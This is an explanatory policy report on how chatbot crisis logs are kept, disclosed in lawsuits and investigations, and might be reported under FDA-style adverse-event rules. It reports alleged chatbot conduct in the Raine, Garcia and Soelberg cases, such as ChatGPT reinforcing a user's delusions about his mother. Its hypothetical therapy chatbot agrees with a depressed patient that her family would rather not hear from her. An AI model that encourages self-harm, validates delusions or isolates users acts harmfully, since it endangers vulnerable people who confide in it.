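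Aggregate statistics raise the fewest privacy problems, except when the numbers are small, as with the app that had three referrals in a month. The operator can withhold totals below ten or so, or publish only yearly figures. It can also add random noise, a method known as differential privacy:

published count = true count + noise

The standard method for adding noise to counts of people uses noise with a typical size of 1/ε, where the operator chooses ε and a smaller value gives more privacy. With ε at 0.5, the published count would be off by two on average. That error makes little difference to a total of 10,000 people but makes a total of three nearly useless. Noise therefore suits published breakdowns by age or region, and the operator can send a regulator the exact total where the law requires it.

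None of these designs helps a family that needs the full conversation, but they let an operator limit the hardest decision, how long to keep the verbatim text, to a fairly small number of transcripts.

### Does recording deter people from seeking help?

If people stay silent because they fear a record will be kept, logging could lead to more deaths than it prevents. No study seems to have tested whether a chatbot's incident records have this effect, so the evidence comes from related settings.

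The best evidence is a randomised trial from 1997, in which Ford and colleagues played 562 Californian high-school students one of three versions of a recorded doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in the first, promised it with exceptions in the second, and didn't mention it in the third. The share of students willing to return was 72% with the complete promise, 62% with the qualified one and 53% with none. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive matters, compared with 39% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality.

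These students were describing what they would do in an imagined situation, with a doctor rather than a chatbot. Still, the results suggest that exceptions to confidentiality deter some teenagers, and that explaining the exceptions honestly is better than not mentioning them. SB 1119 requires operators to tell children with a linked parent account that a parent may hear about signs of danger. On this evidence, the warning may reduce trust less than operators fear, particularly if it also explains what stays private.

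People also seem to hold back when they think a person is watching. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed software controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a human did. Users who learn that staff read flagged chats might hold back too. An operator can't avoid this by hiding the review, since users would eventually find out, as they did with Crisis Text Line.

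People may fear the consequences of a record more than the record itself. Fear of police visits keeps some people from calling helplines. If chatbot users share that fear, a log that only engineers can see would deter fewer of them than one that can lead to a police visit. Operators could test part of this by showing randomly chosen groups accurate but differently worded privacy notices and comparing how often each group mentions distress, which would require only group totals.

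## Who can obtain the logs in a lawsuit or investigation?

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant records, including a chatbot's transcripts and event logs. Police and regulators have their own powers to demand records, and no established privilege covers what a person tells a chatbot in a crisis. Access to the logs therefore depends mostly on whether the operator still has them and whether the person asking has grounds to sue.

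### The rules on evidence

Suppose the 15-year-old boy from the earlier example seriously harms himself a week after the conversation and his mother sues the operator in federal court. Her lawyers ask for his chats, the classifier's scores and the reviewer's notes. They also ask for 50,000 other flagged conversations, which might show that flags often came late.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand records from the other. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the records must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportional to the needs of the case. To decide whether it is proportional, a judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources and access to the information, and whether the likely benefit justifies the burden. The boy's own records easily meet both requirements. The 50,000 conversations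 are relevant if his mother claims that the product was badly designed, but they are other people's. A judge might order the operator to produce only a random sample, or only the times and scores, which it could supply quickly if it stored them apart from the transcripts.

Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, even before anyone files it, the company must stop deleting records that may matter, a step called a legal hold. A letter from the mother's lawyer clearly triggers this duty, but a flag alone probably doesn't, because an operator with thousands of flags a week can't expect a lawsuit over each one. An operator with a 30-day deletion schedule could therefore lawfully delete the boy's chats before anyone thought of suing, unless a statute such as SB 1119 required it to keep them.

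Rule 37(e) governs penalties for losing electronic records. It applies only if a party should have kept the records, didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure that harm, such as barring the operator from arguing that the missing chats were innocuous. The harshest penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, not just that it was careless. The judge can then tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them. The boy's phone might still hold the text of his chats, so the operator could argue that they weren't lost, but the phone wouldn't hold the risk scores.

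Many chatbot cases are in state courts, which have their own rules on lost records. California's rules generally bar sanctions against a party whose systems destroyed records through routine, good-faith operation, but the party still has a duty to preserve evidence.

A protective order limits who may see the records the parties exchange and how those people may use them. The order might allow only the mother's lawyers and experts to read the other users' conversations. But when a party files a record with the court, the public can generally see it unless a judge seals it.

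On 3 December 2026, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed in the Tumbler Ridge cases and ordered their release on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge found no compelling reason for secrecy, partly because the press had already reported many of the conversations. The release omits advice on weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs themselves had asked to redact. It includes possible sexual content because ChatGPT's responses to a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" are a central issue in the cases.

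OpenAI had also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but in more than a month nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest. The person who wrote the chats is dead, and a living user might have persuaded the judge to redact more.

### Logs in the chatbot death cases

Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The complaint relies heavily on counts from the logs, alleging that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

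That ratio is striking but hard to interpret. A chatbot usually writes far more than its user, and every referral to the 988 line by its full name, which contains the word "suicide", could have added to ChatGPT's total. Someone would have to read the transcript to separate referrals from replies that encouraged him, because a word count combines them.

The complaint's figures on OpenAI's own flags may matter more. It alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If the software produced these scores during the conversations, they are evidence that OpenAI had a warning and could have acted on it. Scores from a classifier run on the transcript afterwards would show only what the software could have detected. The time of each score would settle when it was produced, and the threshold in force during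 the conversations would show whether the flags should have triggered a response. According to Bloomberg Government, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quoted his chats without enough context. It filed fuller transcripts of the same chats under seal.

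In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also asked Adam's family for a list of people who attended his memorial, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". A defendant in a wrongful-death case can legitimately investigate other causes, and friends may know things that the transcript doesn't show. But a guest list and eulogies seem only distantly related to what the chatbot did, and a judge could narrow such a demand or restrict who sees the material.

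Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with Character.AI personas, and the complaint quoted some of those conversations. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

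Garcia told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that she hadn't been allowed to see her son's final words because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets. Protective orders sometimes let lawyers read material that their own clients can't. That restriction makes sense for a classifier's threshold, which a competitor or a determined user could exploit, but is much harder to justify for a child's last messages. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will evaluate her son's logs.

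The third case was brought on behalf of a person who didn't write the chats. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. First County Bank, which represents her estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions about her. Dataconomy (2025) describes an exchange in which ChatGPT suggested that she either was actively protecting a printer he was suspicious of or had unknowingly been conditioned to keep it switched on.

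The estate's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history (Fortune, 2025). The estate also alleges that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement as the reason, according to Dataconomy. The estate could still quote some conversations because Soelberg had posted videos of them online. OpenAI told Courthouse News that it would review the filings and was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. Soelberg's own estate sued separately later in December 2025.

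Without those videos, Adams's family might never have known enough to sue. A bereaved parent can sometimes open a child's phone, but Adams had no account of her own to export. Discovery helps such families only after they file a complaint with enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss.

### When other people's chats become evidence

The largest dispute over chatbot logs so far is a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their work. They want the conversations of users, who aren't parties to the case, as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced that work.

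Ona Wang, the judge in charge of discovery, at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. In January 2025 she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's later answers didn't say whether it would, so in May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user or a privacy law required deletion.

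Someone who had confided in ChatGPT and then deleted the conversation would therefore have been wrong to think it was gone. One user, Hunt, learned of the order by chance in an online forum and asked the court to cancel it, but the judge rejected his request, according to *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*. Hunt had argued that keeping only ChatGPT's replies wouldn't have protected him either, because replies often restate the question. He is right, particularly for a conversation about suicide.

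Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the parties agreed OpenAI's duty to save new data under the order stopped on 26 September 2025, though the company had to keep most of what it had already set aside. The agreement excluded chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, to comply with privacy law there, but made no such exception for chats that Americans had deleted that summer.

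OpenAI and the publishers also disagreed about how many conversations the publishers could read. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 it proposed instead to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' work. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI compared the publishers' demand to letting people who sue Google dig through tens of millions of Gmail users' private emails.

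Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations anyway. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that District Judge Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Stein reasoned that conversations that didn't reproduce any articles could still matter, since OpenAI might use them to support its fair-use defence. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users enough protection, and that OpenAI had found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He also distinguished an earlier case about secret wiretaps, because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

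The last reason is weaker for a person in crisis, who may choose to talk to a chatbot without agreeing to share the conversation with strangers. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same rate held for conversations, the sample would include about 10,000 such conversations, and lawyers in a copyright case would have access to all of them.

Removing identifying details also caused problems. According to a motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". The publishers received a less redacted version in January. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that in March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 78 million and 10 million logs, with the method for protecting users' privacy still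 to be agreed. These logs predate a filter that OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A claimant in a death case might similarly want old logs to compare a chatbot's behaviour before and after a safety update.

The News Plaintiffs asked the court in July 2026 to sanction OpenAI for losing evidence, among other things. They allege that it destroyed billions of chats after the Times sued and kept deleting some after the May order. More than a million conversations chosen for the sample had to be replaced because of deletions. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI made tens of billions of chats unsearchable by compressing them. Rule 37(e) applies less clearly to this second complaint because compressed logs still exist, and a court would have to decide whether they count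 as lost if recovering them is very expensive.

The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). By early November, the copyright claims were awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

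### Families, police and the Federal Trade Commission

People outside these lawsuits have several ways to ask for logs.

| Who asks | Usual means | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A user, or a parent of a young child | Account export or a privacy-law request | The operator may have deleted the text |
| A dead user's estate | State law on digital assets, or a lawsuit | The user may not have consented to disclosure |
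| Another victim, or that person's estate | A lawsuit against the operator | They need enough facts to sue |
| A party to an unrelated lawsuit | A subpoena to the operator | Relevance, privilege and perhaps the Stored Communications Act |
| Police | A search warrant | Probable cause |
| The Federal Trade Commission | A compulsory order or civil subpoena | Its legal authority and the scope of its inquiry |

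Most states have a law on dead people's online accounts. Usually, an executor can get the contents of someone's communications if that person consented, for example through an account setting or in a will, which few 16-year-olds have written. Otherwise the executor may get only a list of who wrote to whom and when. Legislators had email in mind, and such a list is nearly useless for a chatbot because every message is between the user and the chatbot.

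Police can usually get a warrant for one suspect's chats if they show probable cause. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider, so the government needs a warrant to read them. Best Lawyers argues that prompts deserve the same protection because users write them and entrust them to a company, as they do with emails. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a summary of a 2026 conference panel by the law firm Perkins Coie, advises chatbot companies to consider how far the Fourth Amendment and the Stored Communications Act protect chats that police request.

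In a reverse search, investigators start with words and look for whoever wrote them. Police might ask an operator to identify everyone in a city who told its chatbot that month that they wanted to hurt a former partner. Most of those people would have committed no crime, and some would have been trying to calm down. Stanford CIS (2026) summarises legal scholar Paul Ohm's argument that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. An event log that codes each type of risk would make such a search much easier, which is a good reason to store the codes separately from users' identities.

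The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can order companies to provide information for its studies without a warrant or a claimant, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, and how they use what people say in conversations.

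The 2026 inquiry is closer to an enforcement case. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Dated tests, thresholds and incident records may be enough to show whether a company's public promises about safety were true.

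### Do any laws or privileges protect the chats?

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, is the defense against disclosure that operators are most likely to raise. It generally bars providers of communication services and remote computing services from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications, as Colorado Lawyer explains. The act allows disclosure with a user's consent or under a warrant, but has no exception for civil subpoenas.

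Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots is unsettled. The surveillance experts Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado argue that a prompt is the content of a communication even though no second person receives it, according to Stanford CIS. In a 2024 case about social media companies, a California appeals court read the act much more narrowly. It reasoned that the act doesn't cover companies that can use customers' content for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, say the ruling upset a decades-long understanding of the law. California's supreme court later agreed to review the ruling.

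The same reasoning would work against chatbot operators that train models on users' conversations. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge case also ruled against OpenAI, finding that it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reports. The ruling was on sealing, and OpenAI had the burden of persuasion, so another judge with fuller arguments could still disagree.

If the act did apply, it would mostly hurt people like Adams's family. Police could still get a warrant, and a living user could consent to release his own chats. A victim who had never used the chatbot would have neither option.

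A privilege, by contrast, can keep evidence out of a case even when everyone agrees that the evidence exists. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man killed by a police officer wanted the notes from the officer's counselling sessions. The Supreme Court refused and recognised a privilege for confidential communications between a patient and a licensed psychotherapist, including a licensed social worker. It reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that patients would say less without the privilege, so much of the evidence litigants wanted would never exist.

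That reasoning applies fairly well to chatbots. A man who fears that his ex-wife's lawyer will read his chats may not mention that he is suicidal. But the privilege requires a licensed professional, and a general chatbot isn't one. Conversations with a clinic's chatbot that works under a therapist's supervision have a better claim to the privilege, though perhaps not if the chatbot's supplier can read them for its own purposes.

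In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal defendant had used Claude to write reports on his defence strategy. According to Jones Day (2026), the court rejected his claim of attorney-client privilege partly because Claude wasn't his lawyer and partly because users of a public AI platform "do not have substantial privacy interests" in their conversations with it. If other judges accept the second reason, it would also weaken an argument for therapist privilege.

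Courts have ruled differently on this question. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, a judge blocked a business plaintiff from obtaining a former company president's ChatGPT records through a subpoena to OpenAI. The judge treated the records as work product (material prepared for a lawsuit), and the plaintiff planned to appeal. This reasoning protects people who use a chatbot to prepare for litigation, but not someone who writes to one about despair with no lawsuit in mind.

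In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Sam Altman called for a new "AI privilege", writing that talking to an AI system should be like talking to a doctor or lawyer. His obvious interest in keeping OpenAI's logs out of court doesn't make the argument wrong. The privilege's effect would depend heavily on who held it. A patient holds the therapist privilege and can waive it, and courts often treat a lawsuit over psychological harm as a waiver. If AI privilege worked the same way, the Raines could use their son's chats against OpenAI, and OpenAI couldn't invoke the privilege to stop them.

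The Adams case would be harder because Soelberg's estate would hold the privilege and might refuse to share his chats with his mother's estate. Any new privilege for users would need an exception for cases in which the chatbot's conduct is in dispute, so that an operator could not benefit when a dead user's estate withholds the chats.

### Do lawsuits lead companies to keep less?

Operators have an incentive to delete transcripts early. An operator that keeps them for two years may have to search them, redact them and explain them to a jury, and it could avoid most of this by deleting them after a week, provided that it had no duty to keep them. In a notice quoted by Willison, OpenAI told business customers with a zero-retention agreement that the 2025 order in the copyright case didn't affect their data, because OpenAI had never stored it. If a companion app used OpenAI's models under such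 an agreement, OpenAI would have no copy of the app's conversations, and the app's operator could choose to keep none either.

No study seems to have measured whether AI companies shorten retention because of lawsuits. The best evidence comes from an antitrust case brought by Epic Games and others, in which a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' internal chats. The chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone changed a setting, and Google left that choice to individual employees even after the litigation began. The case shows that a large technology company will let potentially damaging messages be deleted, but customers' data is worth much more to a company than employees' chats, so companies may be less willing to delete it.

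AI companies also have reasons to keep more records. In August 2025 Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who let it train models on their conversations. Rule 37(e) was rewritten in 2015 partly because companies, fearing sanctions, were spending heavily to save everything. With reasons both to keep records and to delete them, operators will probably keep whatever is useful for training and delete what is useful mainly to investigators. The most obvious things to delete would be old risk scores, superseded thresholds and reviewers' candid notes, unless the law gave incident reviews new protection.

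Deleting logs can also hurt the operator. Suppose the boy's mother has screenshots in which the chatbot encourages him to hide his feelings from her. If the operator has deleted everything, it can't show that the crisis card appeared at 22:31:42, that he pressed the link, or that the chatbot had urged him the week before to talk to her. OpenAI needed the surviving conversations to say that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

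Losing the logs usually hurts the claimant more than the operator, because the claimant has to prove the case. If the boy's phone is broken and the operator's copy is gone, his mother may be unable to show what the chatbot said. She could ask for sanctions, but she would probably get none if the operator had followed its normal 30-day deletion schedule and had no reason to expect a lawsuit. A partial log can mislead in favor of either side. If the operator kept only the flagged messages, the jury might see the chatbot ignore him for 17 minutes but not the weeks in which it had helped him, or see one timely referral but not the months of isolation that preceded it.

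## What does medical device adverse-event reporting teach?

Lawyers can usually obtain a chatbot operator's records only after somebody decides to sue. Medical device makers, by contrast, have had to report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1984, whether or not anyone sues. A general duty to report harm from chatbots could follow this model, and forty years of experience with it provide evidence of how such a duty fails.

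Few chatbots fall under these rules, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose FDA has authorised a chatbot that treats depression, and a hospital prescribes it to a 31-year-old woman in January 2027. She talks to it most evenings for seven weeks. Each time she mentions suicide, it shows her a crisis number, as its maker intended, but it also repeatedly agrees with her that her family would rather not hear from her. She attempts suicide on Sunday 28 February and survives after several days in intensive care. A nurse at the hospital learns of the attempt on Monday 1 March.

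### Who reports, and how soon

Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), contains the rules for reporting adverse events. In medical regulation, an adverse event is a death, injury or other harm that a product may have caused or contributed to.

| Who | What they must report, and to whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, to FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases |
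| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Deaths, to FDA and the maker; serious injuries, to the maker | 10 work days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries, to FDA and the maker; certain malfunctions, to the maker | 30 calendar days |
| Distributor | Nothing, but it must keep records of complaints | None |
| Doctor's office, patient or relative | Nothing, but they can report voluntarily | None |

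The hospital must therefore tell the maker about the woman by 15 March. If the maker first hears of her that day, its report to FDA is due on 14 April, more than six weeks after the attempt. If she had died, the hospital would also have had to tell FDA directly by 15 March. If a psychiatrist in private practice had prescribed the chatbot, only the maker would have had to report, because the rules exempt doctors' offices.

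The 5-day deadline applies when an event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when FDA requests such reports in writing. If the maker learned from its analysis that a recent update had led the chatbot to discourage hundreds of patients from contacting their families, the maker would have a week to report instead of a month.

The maker's 30 days to report start when any of its employees acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. This rule works well for a pacemaker company, which hears about injuries from doctors and sales staff. A chatbot company may hear from the patient herself, through its software. Suppose the woman tells the chatbot about her attempt from her hospital bed, and a classifier flags the message, but no employee reads it. A classifier isn't an employee, so the 30 days probably don't start. A company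 that reviews fewer flags would then have fewer events to report.

The maker must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (text as of June 2026). If the hospital's report is incomplete, the maker must seek the missing facts and, if it can't get them, explain how it tried. None of the state chatbot laws described earlier requires an operator to investigate a particular death.

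### A low threshold of suspicion

A device maker must report when information from any source reasonably suggests that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, even if the maker doesn't believe it did. The information can be an opinion, so under the same standard a relative's letter blaming a chatbot could be enough. The causes covered include inadequate design, labelling and user error as well as outright failure.

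FDA's 2016 guidance, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers*, confirms that a device can work properly and still contribute to a death or serious injury. If AI incident rules took the same approach, a company whose chatbot was designed to be agreeable couldn't avoid a report by showing that it worked as intended. The European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act may not cover such cases.

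The maker also need not report if a person qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the device didn't contribute to the event. Qualified people include doctors and nurses, but also risk managers and biomedical engineers. The maker's own risk manager could decide that the woman's depression fully explains her suicide attempt, and the company would then send nothing to FDA. With suicide, such an alternative explanation is nearly always available.

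A serious injury is one that is life-threatening, that permanently damages the body or impairs one of its functions, or that needs medical treatment to prevent such damage. The woman's injury qualifies because it threatened her life. The definition would be much harder to apply to a man who spends three weeks convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, loses his job and then recovers. Temporary harm counts as serious mainly when it endangers life or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage, and the rules have no specific provision for psychological harm.

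### Reporting faults before anyone is hurt

A medical device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The manufacturer must report a malfunction if a repeat of it would probably kill or seriously injure someone, or play a part in doing so. The FDA tells manufacturers to presume that it will happen again, so they can't argue that it was a one-time event.

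Suppose a bug stops the crisis card from appearing for 40 minutes one night, and no patient is harmed. The maker would still have to report the bug, because a suicidal patient might see no crisis number if it happened again. The law therefore requires makers to report near misses, at least those caused by a fault. Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, FDA expects the maker to report every later occurrence, generally until two years pass without another such harm or the maker has data showing that the risk is remote.

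The definition of a malfunction would not cover the case of the man with the debts. His first remark scored 0.74, below the threshold of 0.80, so the software worked as its maker had configured it. But a device's performance specifications include every claim in its labelling. If a chatbot's label said that it detected 90% of suicidal statements, and a review found that it detected 60%, the shortfall would count as a malfunction. Operators of ordinary chatbots rarely publish a detection rate, and requiring them to publish one would give regulators a standard for measuring failures.

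### The file behind the report

The maker must keep an "event file" for every event it considers. eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records* lists the file's contents, including information about the event, copies of any reports, and the maker's deliberations over whether it had to report. FDA staff can read and copy the file during an inspection. If the risk manager decides not to report the woman's case, the file must include the reasons.

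Requiring chatbot operators to record decisions not to report would work well. A regulator investigating the Tumbler Ridge case could then have asked OpenAI for the record.

Hospitals keep event files for two years from the event. Manufacturers keep them for two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer. A hip implant has a fairly clear expected life, but a chatbot version may be in service for only a few weeks, so the two-year minimum would probably apply. That is a year less than California's SB 1119 requires for certain conversations with children.

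The file contains only information the maker has, and Part 803 doesn't require a maker to keep every transcript in case something happens. A maker that deleted transcripts after 30 days and learned of the woman's attempt on 15 March would already have lost almost five of the seven weeks of conversations.

### One chatbot incident on the form

Makers report electronically, using the fields of FDA's Form 3500A. The table shows some of the entries for the woman's case, assuming the maker updates the chatbot every week.

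| Field | Likely entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Date of event | 28 February | The conversations that may have contributed took seven weeks |
| Model, serial or lot number | The version running on 28 February | She talked to about seven versions |
| Date of manufacture | The release date of that version | The same |
| Device returned for evaluation | No | Nobody can post a chatbot back, and the old version may no longer run |
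| Device problem code | "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" | Nothing broke |
| Maker's conclusion on cause | Unknown | Her illness, her family and the chatbot may all have played a part |
| Relevant medical history | Depression | It invites the reader to discount the chatbot |

The version fields are the easiest to fix, because a maker could list each version with its dates. Weekly updates are also less likely for an authorised device than for a general chatbot, because FDA normally has to clear significant changes unless it has approved a plan for them in advance. But a maker that rents its model from another company might not know about every change the supplier makes.

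The problem code is harder to fix. According to openFDA, the agency's open data service, the fourth most common code from April to August 2026 was for events with no identified problem, used 72,988 times. The most common, used 172,790 times, was for implants that fail to bond with bone. Other common codes cover broken parts, leaks and pumps that stop. In 15,295 cases, the reporter chose the code for when no appropriate code exists.

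None of the most common codes describes a conversation that reinforced a delusion or isolated a patient from her family. The closest is perhaps "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which fits a glucose meter better. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes an international coding scheme in which one of the 27 top-level categories of device problem is for software. An analyst who searched the codes for chatbots that encourage secrecy would find nothing, even if fifty companies had each described such a case in the free text.

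Almost everything useful about the woman's case would be in the written description, which must explain how the device was involved. Other fields on the form work well for simpler facts, such as when the company learned of the event, who reported it and what the company has since changed. A form for chatbots could keep those fields, replace the engineering fields with the triggers, versions and handoff outcomes described earlier, and add codes for what the chatbot did, such as agreeing with a delusion.

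### When is a chatbot a medical device?

Device reporting rules apply to a chatbot only if it is a medical device, which in American law depends mainly on its intended use. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. FDA judges that intent largely from the maker's labels, advertising and other claims, not from how people use the product, so ChatGPT doesn't become a device just because millions of people confide in it.

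Two exceptions free most of the remaining apps from device rules. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. Under its general wellness policy, FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products that make only wellness claims, such as helping people relax or manage stress. An app can therefore usually avoid the rules by claiming to help users feel calmer rather than to treat anxiety, which would make it a device. FDA revised the policy in January 2026, mainly to loosen the limits on wearable sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure, but the revision changed little for chatbots.

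FDA has some room to interpret "low-risk." A breathing-exercise app is clearly low-risk, but an AI companion that talks to suicidal people every night is harder to call low-risk, whatever its advertising promises. FDA could argue that the policy doesn't cover such a product. It would still have to show that the maker intended a medical use, and a careful company will have avoided saying anything that suggests one.

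FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines a digital mental health device, for that meeting, as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including one that increases a patient's access to professionals. FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with depression, and then riskier variants. General-purpose chatbots weren't the subject, and FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on "broadly available generative AI tools".

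The committee therefore discussed products that barely exist and set aside the ones most people in distress use. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, citing the agency, reports that FDA doesn't regulate most of the AI mental health tools now available. This narrow focus is understandable, since an advisory committee can't extend FDA's powers to products that aren't devices. Still, *Paranoid Android*, an account by the law firm AGG, reports that a key question to emerge was whether mental health chatbots should be regulated as devices at all.

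Little has changed in the year since. In December 2025, *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift*, an analysis by another law firm, Venable, reported that FDA had cleared many AI devices but no generative AI tool for mental health. Mengesha and colleagues also found no approved chatbot in May 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to issue guidance on AI, among other subjects, in fiscal year 2027. No guidance specific to mental health chatbots seems to have appeared so far.

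A company can avoid FDA's reporting requirements by changing how it markets its product. A maker that seeks authorisation takes on clinical trials, inspections and a duty to report every suspected suicide attempt. A competitor with much the same software can call it a wellness coach and report nothing to FDA. If only the first company appears in a public database of injuries, it will look more dangerous even though it is the more careful of the two.

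### The public database

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. Before releasing a report, it removes trade secrets, personal and medical details that would invade a patient's privacy, and the names of people who reported voluntarily. An AI incident report that describes someone's conversations in free text would be much harder to redact than a report about a cracked valve.

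In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for adverse events from all the products it regulates, and said it would replace MAUDE that May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that manufacturers' reporting duties stay the same, but that the public should be able to chart device reports and search them back to 1986, compared with about ten years in MAUDE. The law firm warns its clients that claimants' lawyers will use these tools too, and that people may misread the data.

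The FDA's MAUDE database contains reports but not the number of people who use each device, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from it. A public database of chatbot injuries would have the same problem, but worse, because the number of users varies so much between chatbots. It would need to list each operator's user numbers beside the reports.

### How many reports are missing or late

The MAUDE database can't show how many events went unreported. In 1986, GAO found that FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals, and in 1990 Congress responded by requiring hospitals to report. Manufacturers still submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). This is partly by design, since hospitals report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which then reports them to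 FDA. But it makes the public record depend heavily on companies that have a reason to underreport.

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured lateness in makers' first reports of events from September 2019 to December 2022. They compared the date on which each maker said it had learned of an event with the date on which FDA received the report. Physician's Weekly (2025) gives the totals as 13,587 deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 malfunctions. MedTech Dive gives the results:

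| When FDA received the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 15.5% |

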